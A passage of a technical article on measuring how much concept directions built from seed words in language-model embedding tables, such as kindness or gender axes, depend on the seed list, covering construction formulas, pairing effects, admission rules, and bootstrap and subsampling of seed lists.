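# Reporting how much embedding-derived directions depend on the choice of seed words

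## What a seed-built direction is

A seed-built direction is a vector that a researcher computes from the vectors of a few chosen words, called seed words, to represent a concept such as kindness, gender or size inside a language model. Two seed words from opposite poles of the concept, such as "kind" and "cruel", form a seed pair. A seed list contains all the words or pairs used to compute one direction. (Seed words are unrelated to a random seed, the number that starts a random generator.) Researchers use seed-built directions to measure which other words a model associates with the concept, and to push the model's output towards one pole.

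Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the technique to natural language processing in 2016, in work on gender stereotypes. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) describes how neuroscientists and social scientists then used it to study properties of objects, such as size and danger, and social categories, such as affluence, race and morality. In all these uses, researchers choose the seed words by judgement. Another researcher could defend a different list for the same concept and might get a different result, so a finding from a single list is hard to interpret until someone has checked how much it depends on that list.

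### Tokens, vectors and the embedding table

A language model processes text as tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Its embedding table is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, called the token's embedding vector. When given text, the model first replaces each token with its embedding vector.

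Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, stress that the embedding table consists of weights, not activations. Weights are numbers set during training, while activations are computed for each text the model processes. The angle between two rows of the table therefore doesn't depend on the input text.

A single word can have more than one row. In most vocabularies "kind" and "Kind" have different rows, and so do the versions with and without a leading space. Rarer words may be split into several tokens. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 of their 360 rated words because they were not single tokens, while *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of the pieces. A seed list is fully specified only if it gives the exact token forms and the rule for words that split.

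Everything that follows needs three operations on vectors. For a word vector $w$ and a direction $d$, they are the dot product, the length and the cosine:

$$w\cdot d=\sum_i w_i d_i,\qquad \|w\|=\sqrt{w\cdot w},\qquad \cos(w,d)=\frac{w\cdot d}{\|w\|\,\|d\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point opposite ways. The projection of $w$ on $d$ is $w\cdot d/\|d\|$, which measures how far $w$ extends in the direction of $d$. Grand, Blank and colleagues illustrate this with animals in *Semantic projection* (2018). They draw a line from "small" to "large" and project each animal's vector onto it. The projections of "horse" and "tiger" are close together because the animals are similar in size, even though their vectors may be far apart in the full space.

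### Three ways to build the direction

Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the vectors of the seed words at the positive pole, with average $\bar p$, and $q_1,\dots,q_m$ those at the negative pole, with average $\bar q$. Let $\mu$ be the average of all vectors in the vocabulary.

Some concepts have no natural opposite ("food", "law"). For these the analyst takes one category of words and subtracts the vocabulary mean:

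$$d=\bar p-\mu \tag{1}$$

The subtraction removes what the category shares with every other word in the table. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) uses the same reasoning to weight word categories by their deviation from the general mean. It also tries a simpler method, projecting words directly onto the category centres.

Where the concept has two poles, the analyst can subtract one average from the other:

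$$d=\bar p-\bar q \tag{2}$$

An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) define this axis in *SemAxis*. The poles may differ in size, and subtracting the vocabulary mean from both leaves the axis unchanged, since $(\bar p-\mu)-(\bar q-\mu)=\bar p-\bar q$. But the formula treats the poles as mirror images. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions this for race, where one pole may be the unmarked norm and so carry less information than the other.

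Kozlowski and colleagues use a third construction, with ten antonym pairs per concept. They take the difference within each pair, scale it to length one, and average:

$$d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i-q_i}{\|p_i-q_i\|} \tag{3}$$

The scaling stops a pair whose two words happen to lie far apart from dominating the average.

### When the pairing matters

Formula (3) needs to know which word goes with which. Formula (2) does not, even if the analyst thought in pairs when writing the list. With $n$ complete pairs,

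$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)=\bar p-\bar q,$$

and nothing on the right-hand side records who was whose partner. Swap the partners of "kind" and "caring", and the direction stays exactly the same. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, list "paired" and "pooled" averaging as separate methods that are likely to give similar results; for complete one-to-one pairs without scaling, the two are identical. Grand and colleagues averaged all nine differences between {large, big, huge} and {small, little, tiny}, which again comes to $\bar p-\bar q$. Scaling each *word* vector to length one beforehand changes the direction but still leaves pairing irrelevant, because a word's own length has nothing to do with its partner.

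Scaling each *difference*, by contrast, makes the direction depend on how the words are paired, because each pair has weight $1/\|p_i-q_i\|$, which changes with the partner. For example, an invented two-dimensional table has two positive words at (4, 5) and (9, 1) and two negative words at (1, 1) and (4, 1). Formula (2) gives (4, 2) however the words are paired. Formula (3) gives (0.8, 0.4) if they are paired in the order listed and (0.5, 0.5) if they swap partners, so the same four seed words produce two directions 18 degrees apart.

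Pairing also matters when the direction is a principal component, the line along which a set of vectors varies most. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, take the first principal component of the pair differences. This weights pairs in the opposite way from formula (3), because each difference is weighted by its squared length, so widely separated pairs influence the direction most.

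Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, tested how the pairing of seed words affects the resulting direction, using vectors trained on New York Times articles. With the usual gender pairs (man–woman, he–she), one component dominated, and the words at its two ends divided roughly into male and female. When they shuffled the partners, no single component dominated and the two ends became much harder to tell apart. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the whole analysis from the published description because the code was not public, and found the same pattern. For social class, however, Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffled pairs produced a component that explained *more* variance than the one from deliberate pairs such as richest–poorest. Explained variance doesn't test meaning, so this result doesn't show that the shuffled direction measures class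 better. But because pairing can change the direction, it is part of the seed list for any method that uses pairs.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so software may return either $d$ or $-d$. An analyst who recomputes the direction over many seed lists has to orient every result the same way, for instance so that $\bar p$ scores above $\bar q$. Otherwise, half the apparent sign changes may be artefacts.

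### Association scores and steering effects

A seed-built direction can support two sorts of result. One is an association score, which places a target word relative to the concept. For a target word $w$ and the direction $d_L$ built from seed list $L$,

$$A(w;L)=\cos(w,d_L)$$

Some authors report the projection instead of the cosine. The two have the same sign but can rank target words differently, because the cosine also divides by the length of $w$. The raw dot product $w\cdot d_L$ should not be compared across seed lists, because it grows with the length of $d_L$, which depends on the list. Under formula (3), that length reaches one only if all the pairs point the same way.

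If the vectors in the table have a nonzero mean $\mu$, every word's dot product with $d_L$ includes the same constant, $\mu\cdot d_L$, which changes with the seed list. Changing the list can therefore shift every word's score towards the same pole. Subtracting $\mu$ from the target vectors before taking the dot products removes this shift, and a report that relies on the signs of the scores should state whether the analyst did so.

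The other sort of result is a steering effect, the change in the model's output when someone adds the direction to its internals. In the embedding table, this means moving one token's row:

$$E(L)=y\!\left(w+\alpha\|w\|\frac{d_L}{\|d_L\|}\right)-y(w)$$

Here $y$ is a measured output, such as the probability that the model rates "winter" as kind rather than cruel, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Kozlowski and colleagues steered this way with $\alpha=\pm0.35$, then rescaled the resulting vector to its original length.

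Steering more often happens deeper in the network, where the researcher adds a vector to the activations at some layer $l$, turning $h_l$ into $h_l+\alpha\delta_l$. Here $\delta_l$ usually comes from prompts rather than from the embedding table. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, $\delta_l$ comes from activations on multiple-choice questions, each completed once with the answer that matches a behaviour and once with the answer that does not.

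In the one direct comparison, an embedding-built direction worked much less well than prompt-built vectors for steering inside the network. Wang and colleagues wanted Llama-3.1-8B to complete sentences with one word instead of a related one ("bank" instead of "treasury"). On prefixes that already suggested the target word, the prompt-built vectors scored 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2, as rated by another language model. A direction made by subtracting one word's embedding from the other's scored 0.43. It also damaged the text far more, raising perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) by 2.17, compared with 0.19 for the prompt-built vectors. However, they injected the embedding-built direction at layer 11, at a strength chosen for the prompt-built vectors, and built it from a single pair of words. The result is a reason to be wary of using directions from the embedding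 table in the middle of a network, but it is little evidence about steering in the table itself or about longer seed lists.

### What else can vary

Seed words are one source of variation among several, and a spread of results means little until the reader knows which source produced it.

Word vectors depend partly on randomness in training. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 sets of word vectors for each combination of text collection and algorithm, changing only the random seed. Gender scores for most words agreed acceptably across the 32 sets. To study the choice of seed words separately, they first averaged the scores over all 32 sets, so that they would not mistake training noise for disagreement between seed pairs. They note that pre-trained vectors are also affected, because a released set is one of many that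 training could have produced, and they borrow the phrase "fixed randomness" to describe this.

The training text is another source of variation. Antoniak and Mimno retrained their vectors on 20 bootstrap samples of the documents in each collection, so the error bars in their plots of explained variance show how much the results vary with the training documents. A bootstrap over seed words would keep the vectors fixed and resample the seed list, and its error bars would show how much the results vary with the choice of seeds.

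The measured effect of steering depends on the prompts, even when the direction comes from the embedding table, because the analyst has to ask the model something to see a change. Kozlowski and colleagues asked which of two antonyms fits a word better, and averaged over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options. They used the same ten pairs as seeds. Anyone who changes the seed list in such a design should keep the questions fixed, so that the direction and the measurement don't change together.

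The first two sources don't affect conclusions about a particular released model, because its embedding table is fixed. Conclusions about language models in general do have to account for other tables that training might have produced. In both cases, the analyst still chooses the seed list. Building a direction from a new list takes a few vector additions, and rescoring a whole vocabulary takes one matrix multiplication. Measuring steering effects takes more compute because the model has to run again for every list, but it requires no retraining.

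### One word, two lists

Suppose two analysts want a direction for kindness. One thinks of moral concern and chooses "kind" and "caring" against "cruel" and "callous". The other thinks of manner and chooses "gentle" and "soft" against "harsh" and "rough". In an invented two-dimensional table, suppose formula (2) gives the first analyst the direction (3, 1) and the second (1, 3). The cosine between these directions is 0.6, so they are fairly similar. The target word "strict", at (3, −2), has an association score of 0.61 with the first list and −0.26 with the second. It therefore counts as kind on the first list and unkind on the second, though neither analyst has made a mistake.

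A cosine of 0.6 is a fair choice for the illustration. Among the nine lines that Grand and colleagues averaged for each feature, the typical cosine between one line and the mean of the other eight was 0.533. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 are 53 degrees apart. If target vectors pointed every way equally often, the projections of about 30% of them (53/180) would change sign between the two directions. Real target words are not spread so evenly, so the true share has to be measured from the data. The words that could change sign are those nearly at right angles to both directions and those that lie between the two readings of the concept, such as "strict".

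In published cases, changing the seed words has reversed a word's measured gender association. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that a widely used association test rates "door" as more male than "curtain" with the seed words "masculine" and "feminine", but more female with "man" and "woman". They proposed a different score, which for a single pair is the projection of the target word's vector onto the pair's difference vector. They argued that the choice of pair would hardly affect this score as long as the pairs had roughly the same difference vector. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, then computed the score on vectors trained on Google News. "Surgeon" came out male with the pair she–he and female with woman–man. Both pairs are in the standard list of ten that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016.

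## Setting the question and the pool of admissible seed words

"Surgeon" fell on the male side of the gender direction defined by one seed pair and on the female side of the direction defined by another, though both pairs came from the same published list of ten. Even a researcher who adopts that list unaltered can therefore ask how well its pairs agree. Others might ask what ten different pairs would have given, or whether anyone else would have written such a list. The answers to these questions can differ widely, so a standard deviation reported beside an association score can't be interpreted until the analyst says which question it addresses.

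### What the variance ranges over

Suppose an analyst scores "strict" against each of five seed pairs for kindness and averages the scores, as Du and colleagues do with gender pairs. If the scores are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, their average is 0.20 and their standard deviation is $s=0.079$. How uncertain is that average?

If the claim is about these exact five pairs, the choice of seed words adds no uncertainty, because anyone who repeats the calculation on the same table gets 0.20 again. The analyst can still usefully check whether one pair is raising the average.

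If the claim is about pairs the same analyst might equally well have chosen, the five are a sample from a larger pool of $N$ pairs. For lists of $n$ pairs drawn at random without replacement, the standard deviation of the average is approximately

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1-\frac nN}$$

where $s$ stands in for the unknown spread of the whole pool. With a pool of 20 pairs this gives 0.031, and with an unlimited pool 0.035. With a pool of five it gives zero, which is the previous case again.

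A claim about the lists other analysts would write needs other analysts. Say two more people write lists and get averages of −0.10 and 0.05. The standard deviation of the three averages is 0.15, more than four times the figure for an unlimited pool, and the sign is now in doubt. Resampling the first list could not have revealed this, because all its words come from one person's reading of the concept. If $T$ is the score and $a$ the analyst who wrote the list, then

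$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid a)]+\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[T\mid a])$$

The first term is the spread in results across the lists that one analyst might write, averaged over analysts. The second is the spread among the analysts' typical results, and a single list contains no information about it.

| Claim | What varies | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
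| With these seed words, "strict" scores as kind | Nothing; the list is fixed | Leave-one-seed-out influence |
| With seed words of this sort, it scores as kind | Words from one admissible pool | Bootstrap or subsampling |
| Whoever writes the list, it scores as kind | The people writing lists | Agreement between independently written lists |
| On any defensible analysis, it scores as kind | The seed list and other analytic choices | Multiverse analysis |

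The figures from two studies of gender pairs cover different things, so their findings only appear to contradict each other. Du and colleagues pooled 23 pairs and found acceptable internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha (an index of how well a set of items agree) of at least 0.7 in most cases. Zhang and colleagues checked whether ten pairs assign the same gender to each of 320 professions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.45 for a cosine score, 0.42 for the projection score that Ethayarajh and colleagues had proposed as more robust, and 0.29 for a score based on nearest neighbours.

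Kappa here describes agreement between single pairs, while alpha describes the average over all 23, and it rises with the number of pairs. For $k$ pairs with equal variances and an average correlation of $r$,

$$\alpha=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With 23 pairs, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation of only 0.09. Averaging 23 pairs may thus give a fairly stable result even if the pairs are only weakly correlated. The same alpha doesn't show that a result based on a single pair is stable.

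### Where published seed words come from

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Each set covers one category, such as "female", so a direction with two poles uses two sets. Seven of the papers drew seed words from the texts under study, and seven reused words from earlier bias research. Six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences, five picked words by hand, three adapted dictionaries or other lexical resources, two asked crowdworkers, and two used population data such as the US census. Some papers used more than one method. Van der Togt and colleagues reviewed the same 18 papers for their reproduction and confirmed the classification.

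When papers reuse each other's seed words, comparing published lists understates how much independent authors differ. Two papers may agree because one copied from the other, or because both copied from a third. A better test is to ask people to write lists without seeing each other's, as King, Lam and Roberts did for search keywords.

Even so, published lists disagree enough to change conclusions. Antoniak and Mimno used the hypothetical example of a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word vectors on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and, separately, on reviews of history and biography. They then computed the cosine between an averaged vector of unpleasant words and each of six published "female" seed sets from five papers. The six sets gave consistent results in the romance vectors but varied widely in the history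 and biography vectors, so some sets showed no clear difference between the genres and others showed a large one. Results varied in a similar way in vectors trained on a very large collection of Google News text, so the small size of the review collections probably doesn't explain all of the variation. Van der Togt and colleagues also found large differences between the female sets.

One of the six sets, however, consists of stereotypically female occupations ("nanny", "librarians", "hairdresser"), whereas the others consist mostly of words that mean a woman or girl. An analyst comparing rival definitions of "female" should leave it out, because otherwise part of the spread comes from measuring a different concept.

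### Coherence, similarity and shuffled pairs

Antoniak and Mimno also wanted a way to tell whether a direction pulls its own two seed sets apart. They rank the whole vocabulary by cosine with the direction, take the average rank of each set, and call the absolute difference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the coherence of the pair:

$$C=|\bar R_P-\bar R_Q|$$

The experiment used vectors trained on Wikipedia articles and built each direction by subtracting one seed set's average from the other's. A career set paired with a family set scored 0.933. A short female–male pair of sets ("sister", "mother", "aunt" against "brother", "father", "uncle") scored 0.909, while a much longer female–male pair, with words such as "sororal" and "manservant", scored only 0.375. Rare words are a likely reason for the lower score, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

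The lowest score, 0.050, belonged to two sets of surnames meant to represent Black and White Americans. Each set has 20 names, and 19 of them are the same. The shared names cancel in the subtraction, so the whole direction is the vector for "howard" minus the vector for "nelson", divided by 20. A reader who saw only the label "race direction" would not know this. If the rescaling divides ranks by the size of the vocabulary, 0.050 is also the highest score that two such sets can reach, so "howard" and "nelson" must lie at opposite ends of the ranking.

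Low coherence is therefore a good warning of overlapping sets. High coherence is weak evidence of anything, because the analyst tests the direction on the words that built it. For $d=\bar p-\bar q$,

$$\bar p\cdot d-\bar q\cdot d=\|\bar p-\bar q\|^2,$$

which is positive for any two sets with different averages. Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial sets by picking a random word and adding its four nearest neighbours. One pair set "mile, miles, yards, yard, feet" against "example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand", and its coherence rounded to 1.000.

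The generated sets also produced their best-known number. Across pairs of noun sets matched for frequency in the Wikipedia vectors, the cosine between the two sets' averages had a correlation of −0.67 with the share of variance that the first principal component explains. Similar poles, in other words, tend to give a weaker component. The geometry makes this plausible. When the analyst takes principal components of the pair differences without first subtracting their mean, the first component explains at least

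$$\frac{\|\bar p-\bar q\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|p_i-q_i\|^2}$$

of the total, and the numerator shrinks as the two averages approach each other.

Van der Togt and colleagues found the same negative trend in the Wikipedia and New York Times vectors, but in the two Goodreads collections it almost disappeared or turned slightly positive. Coherence fell as similarity rose in all four. The −0.67 applies to only one collection of text, so it does not support a general cut-off for how similar two poles may be.

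Published seed sets for "Black roles" and "White roles" explained more variance than a pair of Black and White name sets. But the "Black roles" set includes "criminal" and "homeless", and the "White roles" set includes "manager" and "executive", so the seeds already contain the stereotype that an analyst might want to measure.

Shuffling how the seed words were paired broke up the dominant gender component but had no significant effect on sets of names. It did change the results for pleasant and unpleasant words and for words about Christianity and Islam, which have no natural pairing. For concepts like these, averaging the words at each pole separately avoids an arbitrary choice of pairs.

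Van der Togt and colleagues did not have the original code for their reproduction, so they needed a long correspondence with Antoniak to fill in missing settings. They never matched the reported vocabulary sizes. For the Wikipedia text, they counted 228,318 distinct words, while the original reported 546,828, and they judged their own count closer to the official figure. These problems do not undermine the finding that seed choice matters.

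A larger limitation is that all this evidence comes from older word vectors, mostly trained on small collections, rather than from the embedding table of a large language model. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) lists seed words among the reasons why bias scores for language models such as BERT are incompatible. But its own experiments vary the sentence templates and the way of extracting a vector, and it relies on Antoniak and Mimno for seed words.

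### Written admission rules

Antoniak and Mimno sort the causes of instability into problems of definition, properties of individual words, and properties of the set as a whole. An analyst can turn each cause into a rule that someone else could apply to a candidate word without asking what the analyst meant. The words that pass form the admissible pool.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, offer a recent model. They have a language model propose words for a demographic group, then have people check them against six criteria. A word must be a label for the group, correctly spelled, unambiguous, free of stereotyped associations, not a compound such as "male developer", and not a proper name. They use the lists to count mentions in text, so their criteria don't cover tokens or vectors. A set of rules for a kindness direction might look like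 this, with thresholds that are only examples:

| Rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Concept definition | Positive words describe active concern for others' welfare; negative words describe indifference to it or pleasure in harm. Words for manner or texture are out. |
| Frequency | At least five occurrences per million words in a named corpus, with the two poles' median frequencies within a factor of two |
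| Part of speech | Adjectives at both poles |
| Ambiguity | The first sense in a named dictionary fits the definition |
| Single token | One token in the tokenizer of every model compared |
| Casing and leading space | Lower case, with a leading space |
| Target words | No target word or inflected form of one, and no word from the questions that measure steering |
| Near-duplicates | One word per word family, and no word at both poles |

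The definition of the concept settles most questions about which seed words are admissible. It would have shown that the two analysts were measuring different concepts, since one read kindness as moral concern and the other as a gentle manner. It would also exclude words that already carry the association being tested. Antoniak and Mimno found "mom" and "mum" in a published seed set for domestic work, so any finding from that set that domestic work is female is partly circular.

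Frequency matters for a reason that Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out for the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares cosines with two sets of seed words. Take a target word $w$ that has the same dot product $c$ with seed words $x$ and $y$, and so favours neither. The difference between its cosines is

$$\cos(w,x)-\cos(w,y)=\frac{c}{\|w\|}\left(\frac1{\|x\|}-\frac1{\|y\|}\right)$$

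This is zero only when $c$ is zero or the two seed vectors have the same length. In the word vectors they studied, length depends on frequency, so a neutral word can look biased just because one seed word is more common than the other. Applying formula (2) to the raw vectors avoids the problem, since $w\cdot(x-y)=0$, but the problem returns if every word vector is first scaled to length one. The link between length and frequency may differ in a language model's embedding table, so the analyst can measure the lengths and report them for each pole.

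Rare words also add noise. Du and colleagues found that the share of target words with poor reliability across random seeds was about ten times higher in a full vocabulary than among the 10,000 most frequent English words. Singular gender pairs such as boy–girl were also more reliable than plural ones, so there is reason to fix the grammatical form along with the part of speech.

The ambiguity rule is awkward to apply because a token has one row in the embedding table for all its senses. "Kind" also means "type", and much of its use in ordinary text has nothing to do with kindness, so a strict rule would exclude the word that names the concept. The analyst may make an exception, or run lists with and without the word, but should write that decision into the rules.

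The rules on single tokens, casing and spaces follow from how the embedding table works but have had little direct testing. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who scored "professor", "professors", "Professor" and "PROFESSOR" against ten gender pairs and found that the scores varied with both the word's form and the pair. If capitalised words are more common at one pole than the other, the direction will partly represent capitalisation. Requiring single tokens biases the pool towards common words and shrinks it further with every tokenizer the analyst adds.

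A target word must not be in the seed list, because it would contribute to its own score. If $w$ is one of $n$ positive seed words, then $w\cdot d$ under formula (2) contains the term $\|w\|^2/n$, which is positive whatever the concept. With five positive seed words, this term is a fifth of the target's squared length.

Near-duplicates give one idea extra weight and make a list look longer than it is. One published "Asian" set, once lower-cased, becomes "asian, asian, asian, asia, china, asia". A bootstrap would treat that as six observations, although it has only three distinct words, two of them from the same family. Inflected forms cause a similar problem but are harder to notice. text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial for an R package, scores eight published soft–hard pairs by how parallel each pair's difference is to the others. Soft–hard, softest–hardest and softer–harder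 score highest, from 0.23 to 0.30, while the other five range from just below zero to 0.19. The top three may score highest mainly because they are inflected forms of the same pair.

### Fixing the rules before seeing results

Rules written after the results are known can make a chosen answer look principled. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how easily one can get a desired WEAT score by choosing the seed words. With one word in each set, the test's effect size is the difference between two target scores divided by their standard deviation, and that standard deviation is half the absolute difference. The effect size is therefore always 2 or −2, the maximum in either direction, however small the difference. The opposite results for "door" and "curtain" came from this test. Both were statistically significant, while a third pair, boyish–girlish, gave an inconclusive result.

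In that example, an "adjectives only" rule admits masculine–feminine and excludes woman–man, so "door" comes out male. A "nouns only" rule does the reverse, so "door" comes out female. Both rules sound neutral, and a reader who sees only the final rule can't tell whether the analyst chose it for its result. Dating the rules shows whether they were set before the result was known.

Setting the rules early doesn't remove the need to report a spread. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that "dog" was more male than "cat" when the seed pair was masculine–feminine, but more female when it was manly–womanly. Both pairs are adjectives with a plain gender meaning, so most sensible rules would admit both. The analyst then has to keep both in the pool and show that they disagree.

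Changing seed words after seeing the results can bias them even when the analyst is honest. An analyst who gets an odd result may reasonably replace a doubtful seed word, but is less likely to look for doubtful words when the result is welcome. The bias can be large. If ten lists give scores that scatter independently and normally around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.15, the highest score will be 0.23 too high on average.

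Before setting the pool, analysts can inspect the seed words' tokens, frequencies and vector lengths, but they should not yet look at association scores for target words or at steering effects. Screening seed words by how well they agree with each other is a borderline case. The text2map tutorial follows a published procedure that identifies "delicate" in the pair delicate–dense as the weak word in the soft–hard list, tries a large vocabulary in its place, and has a person examine the 100 best-scoring substitutes. The human check is essential because high-scoring substitutes can be unsuitable. In the tutorial's small demonstration with 100 random words, the best partner for "dense" was "vomitous". An analyst can include such a screen in the rules if it runs before any target word is scored. After the screen, good agreement within the list is no longer evidence that the list is sound, because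 the analyst selected the words for it.

The analyst saves a dated file with the rules, the candidate words and their sources, and asks someone who hasn't seen any results to apply the rules and note why each rejected word failed. If a rule later turns out to be unworkable, for example because it leaves only three words at one pole, the analyst can change it but must report the date, the reason, and the results under both versions wherever the old one can still produce a list.

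## Bootstrapping and subsampling a seed list

Once the rules and the list are fixed, the analyst can estimate how much the result would change if the same rules had produced different words. If the full pool of words the rules allow has been written down and is much larger than the list, the analyst can draw new lists from the pool. Often only the list exists, because its author wrote ten pairs and didn't record other candidates. The bootstrap and subsampling then draw from the list instead.

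### The two procedures

For a list of $n$ seed pairs, the bootstrap works like this:

1. Draw $n$ pairs at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some pairs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Build the direction from the drawn pairs with the original formula, and orient it the same way.
3. Recompute the result, whether that is the association scores of the target words or a steering effect.
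4. Repeat many times.
5. Report the standard deviation of the results, called the bootstrap standard error, with a histogram or a few percentiles.

Subsampling changes the first step so that the analyst draws only $m$ of the $n$ pairs, without replacement. The standard deviation in the last step then needs a correction, derived below.

The embedding table, vocabulary mean, target words and any prompts stay the same across draws. The analyst should score all the target words with each drawn list, so that the results also show how the difference between two words' scores varies. If changing the list raises or lowers the scores for "winter" and "summer" together, the gap between them may be steady even though neither score is.

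Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 draws for routine use, so that two people who analyse the same data do not reach different answers because of random resampling. He approximates the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $r$ draws as $1/\sqrt{2r}$, which is 10% for 50 draws, 5% for 200 and under 1% for 10,000. Association scores take little compute, so 10,000 draws are practical. Steering effects need a fresh run of the model for every list, so 200 draws may have to be enough. A very short list needs no random draws, because $n$ pairs give only $\binom{2n-1}{n}$ distinct bootstrap lists, which is 10 for three pairs and 6,435 for eight. The analyst can compute the result for every list and weight it by the list's probability.

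Neither procedure improves the original estimate. Hesterberg stresses that a bootstrap distribution is centred on the observed result rather than the true value. The average cosine score over the draws is usually a little worse than the original, because a list with repeated or missing pairs gives a noisier direction. The noise lengthens $d$ without bringing it closer to the target word, so the cosines shrink towards zero. The score to report is the one from the full list, with the draws used only to estimate its spread.

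The bootstrap spread is also slightly too small when the seed list is short. For a mean, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is a 6% shortfall for eight pairs. If the analyst draws each pole separately, $n$ is the number of words at one pole. Grand and colleagues used three words per pole, for which the shortfall would be 18%. The analyst can remove the shortfall by drawing $n-1$ items instead of $n$, from each pole if the poles are drawn separately.

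Readers can't tell from the word "bootstrap" alone which procedure an author ran. The guide to LSX, an R package that scores texts from seed words, is titled *Selection of seed words* and recommends the function `bootstrap_lss()` for judging whether each seed word is suitable. According to the code in *R/bootstrap.R*, the function refits the model on each seed word alone or, optionally, on all but one, with no random sampling. In SentProp, discussed below, the term refers to subsampling.

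### Pairs, poles and word families

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the original items were drawn, while keeping the group sizes fixed. If the author chose seed words in pairs, such as "kind" and "cruel", the analyst resamples whole pairs. If the author wrote a separate list for each pole, the analyst resamples each list separately.

The choice affects the spread even where it has no effect on the direction. Under formula (2) the direction is the same however the words are paired. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out the same thing for vectors built from activations, and adds that the average cosine between the individual differences and the vector does depend on the pairing. Let $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_q^2$ be the variances of the target word's dot products with the positive and the negative seed words, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the covariance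 between partners. The variance of $w\cdot d$ when the analyst draws pairs is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2-2\sigma_{pq}}{n}$$

Resampling the two poles separately drops the covariance between paired seed words from the variance estimate. Suppose a target word has dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with three positive seed words and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0 with their partners. The difference is 0.1 for every pair, so a bootstrap over pairs gives a standard error of zero. A bootstrap over separate poles gives 0.13, which is larger than the score of 0.1.

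The appropriate figure depends on how the list was made. If choosing "softer" committed the author to "harder", any other list would also have had matched partners, and the smaller figure is appropriate. If someone paired up two finished lists for neatness, the covariance comes from an arbitrary ordering, and the larger figure is appropriate. For formula (3) and the principal-component method, the analyst always draws pairs.

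Inflected forms need different treatment. The eight pairs in the text2map tutorial included soft–hard, softer–harder and softest–hardest, but the second and third follow from the first. A bootstrap that treats them as three independent choices overstates how much evidence the list contains. *The Jackknife Estimation Method* (2016), an introduction to a related technique that leaves items out, warns that the method is inappropriate for correlated data. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview people in clusters, and they solve it by leaving out a whole cluster at a time, as *Estimation of confidence intervals for decompositions and other complex demographic estimators* describes. The equivalent for seed words is to leave out a whole word family at a time.

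Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, introduced SentProp, a method that rates words as positive or negative starting from ten positive and ten negative seed words. Their positive seed words for Twitter include "love", "loved" and "loves". To check robustness, they reran the method on 50 random subsets of seven words from each list. Only one of the 120 possible subsets of seven positive words leaves out all three forms of "love", so the chance that at least one of the 50 runs omitted the word was about one in three. An ordinary bootstrap of the ten words would omit all three forms in 3% of draws. If the three forms are resampled as a single unit, the list has eight units, and a bootstrap omits "love" in 34% of draws.

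An analyst can include all of a family's members whenever it is drawn, which keeps the original direction at the centre of the distribution but lets the length of the list vary between draws. Alternatively, the analyst can average the members into one vector beforehand. This keeps the length constant but changes the direction, because the soft–hard family's share of the weight would fall from three eighths to one sixth. The main result then has to use the averaged version too. The rule of admitting only one word per family removes this choice, but an analyst testing someone else's published list still has to make it.

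### The correction for subsampling

Any two seven-word subsets of a ten-word list share at least four words. Results from such subsets therefore vary less than results from separately written lists would, so their raw standard deviation makes the list look more stable than it is. When the result is a mean over seed words or pairs, a standard formula gives the amount by which this standard deviation is too small.

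Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the scores of the individual pairs, and $s^2$ their variance, computed with $n-1$ in the denominator. The standard error of the full-list mean is $s/\sqrt n$, and this is the quantity the analyst wants. The earlier formula for a finite pool, which Kolenikov gives in *Resampling inference with complex survey data*, applies here with the list itself as the pool. The mean of a random subset of $m$ pairs then has variance

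$$V_m=\frac{s^2}{m}\left(1-\frac mn\right)=\frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{n-m}{m}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=\sqrt{V_m}\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}}$$

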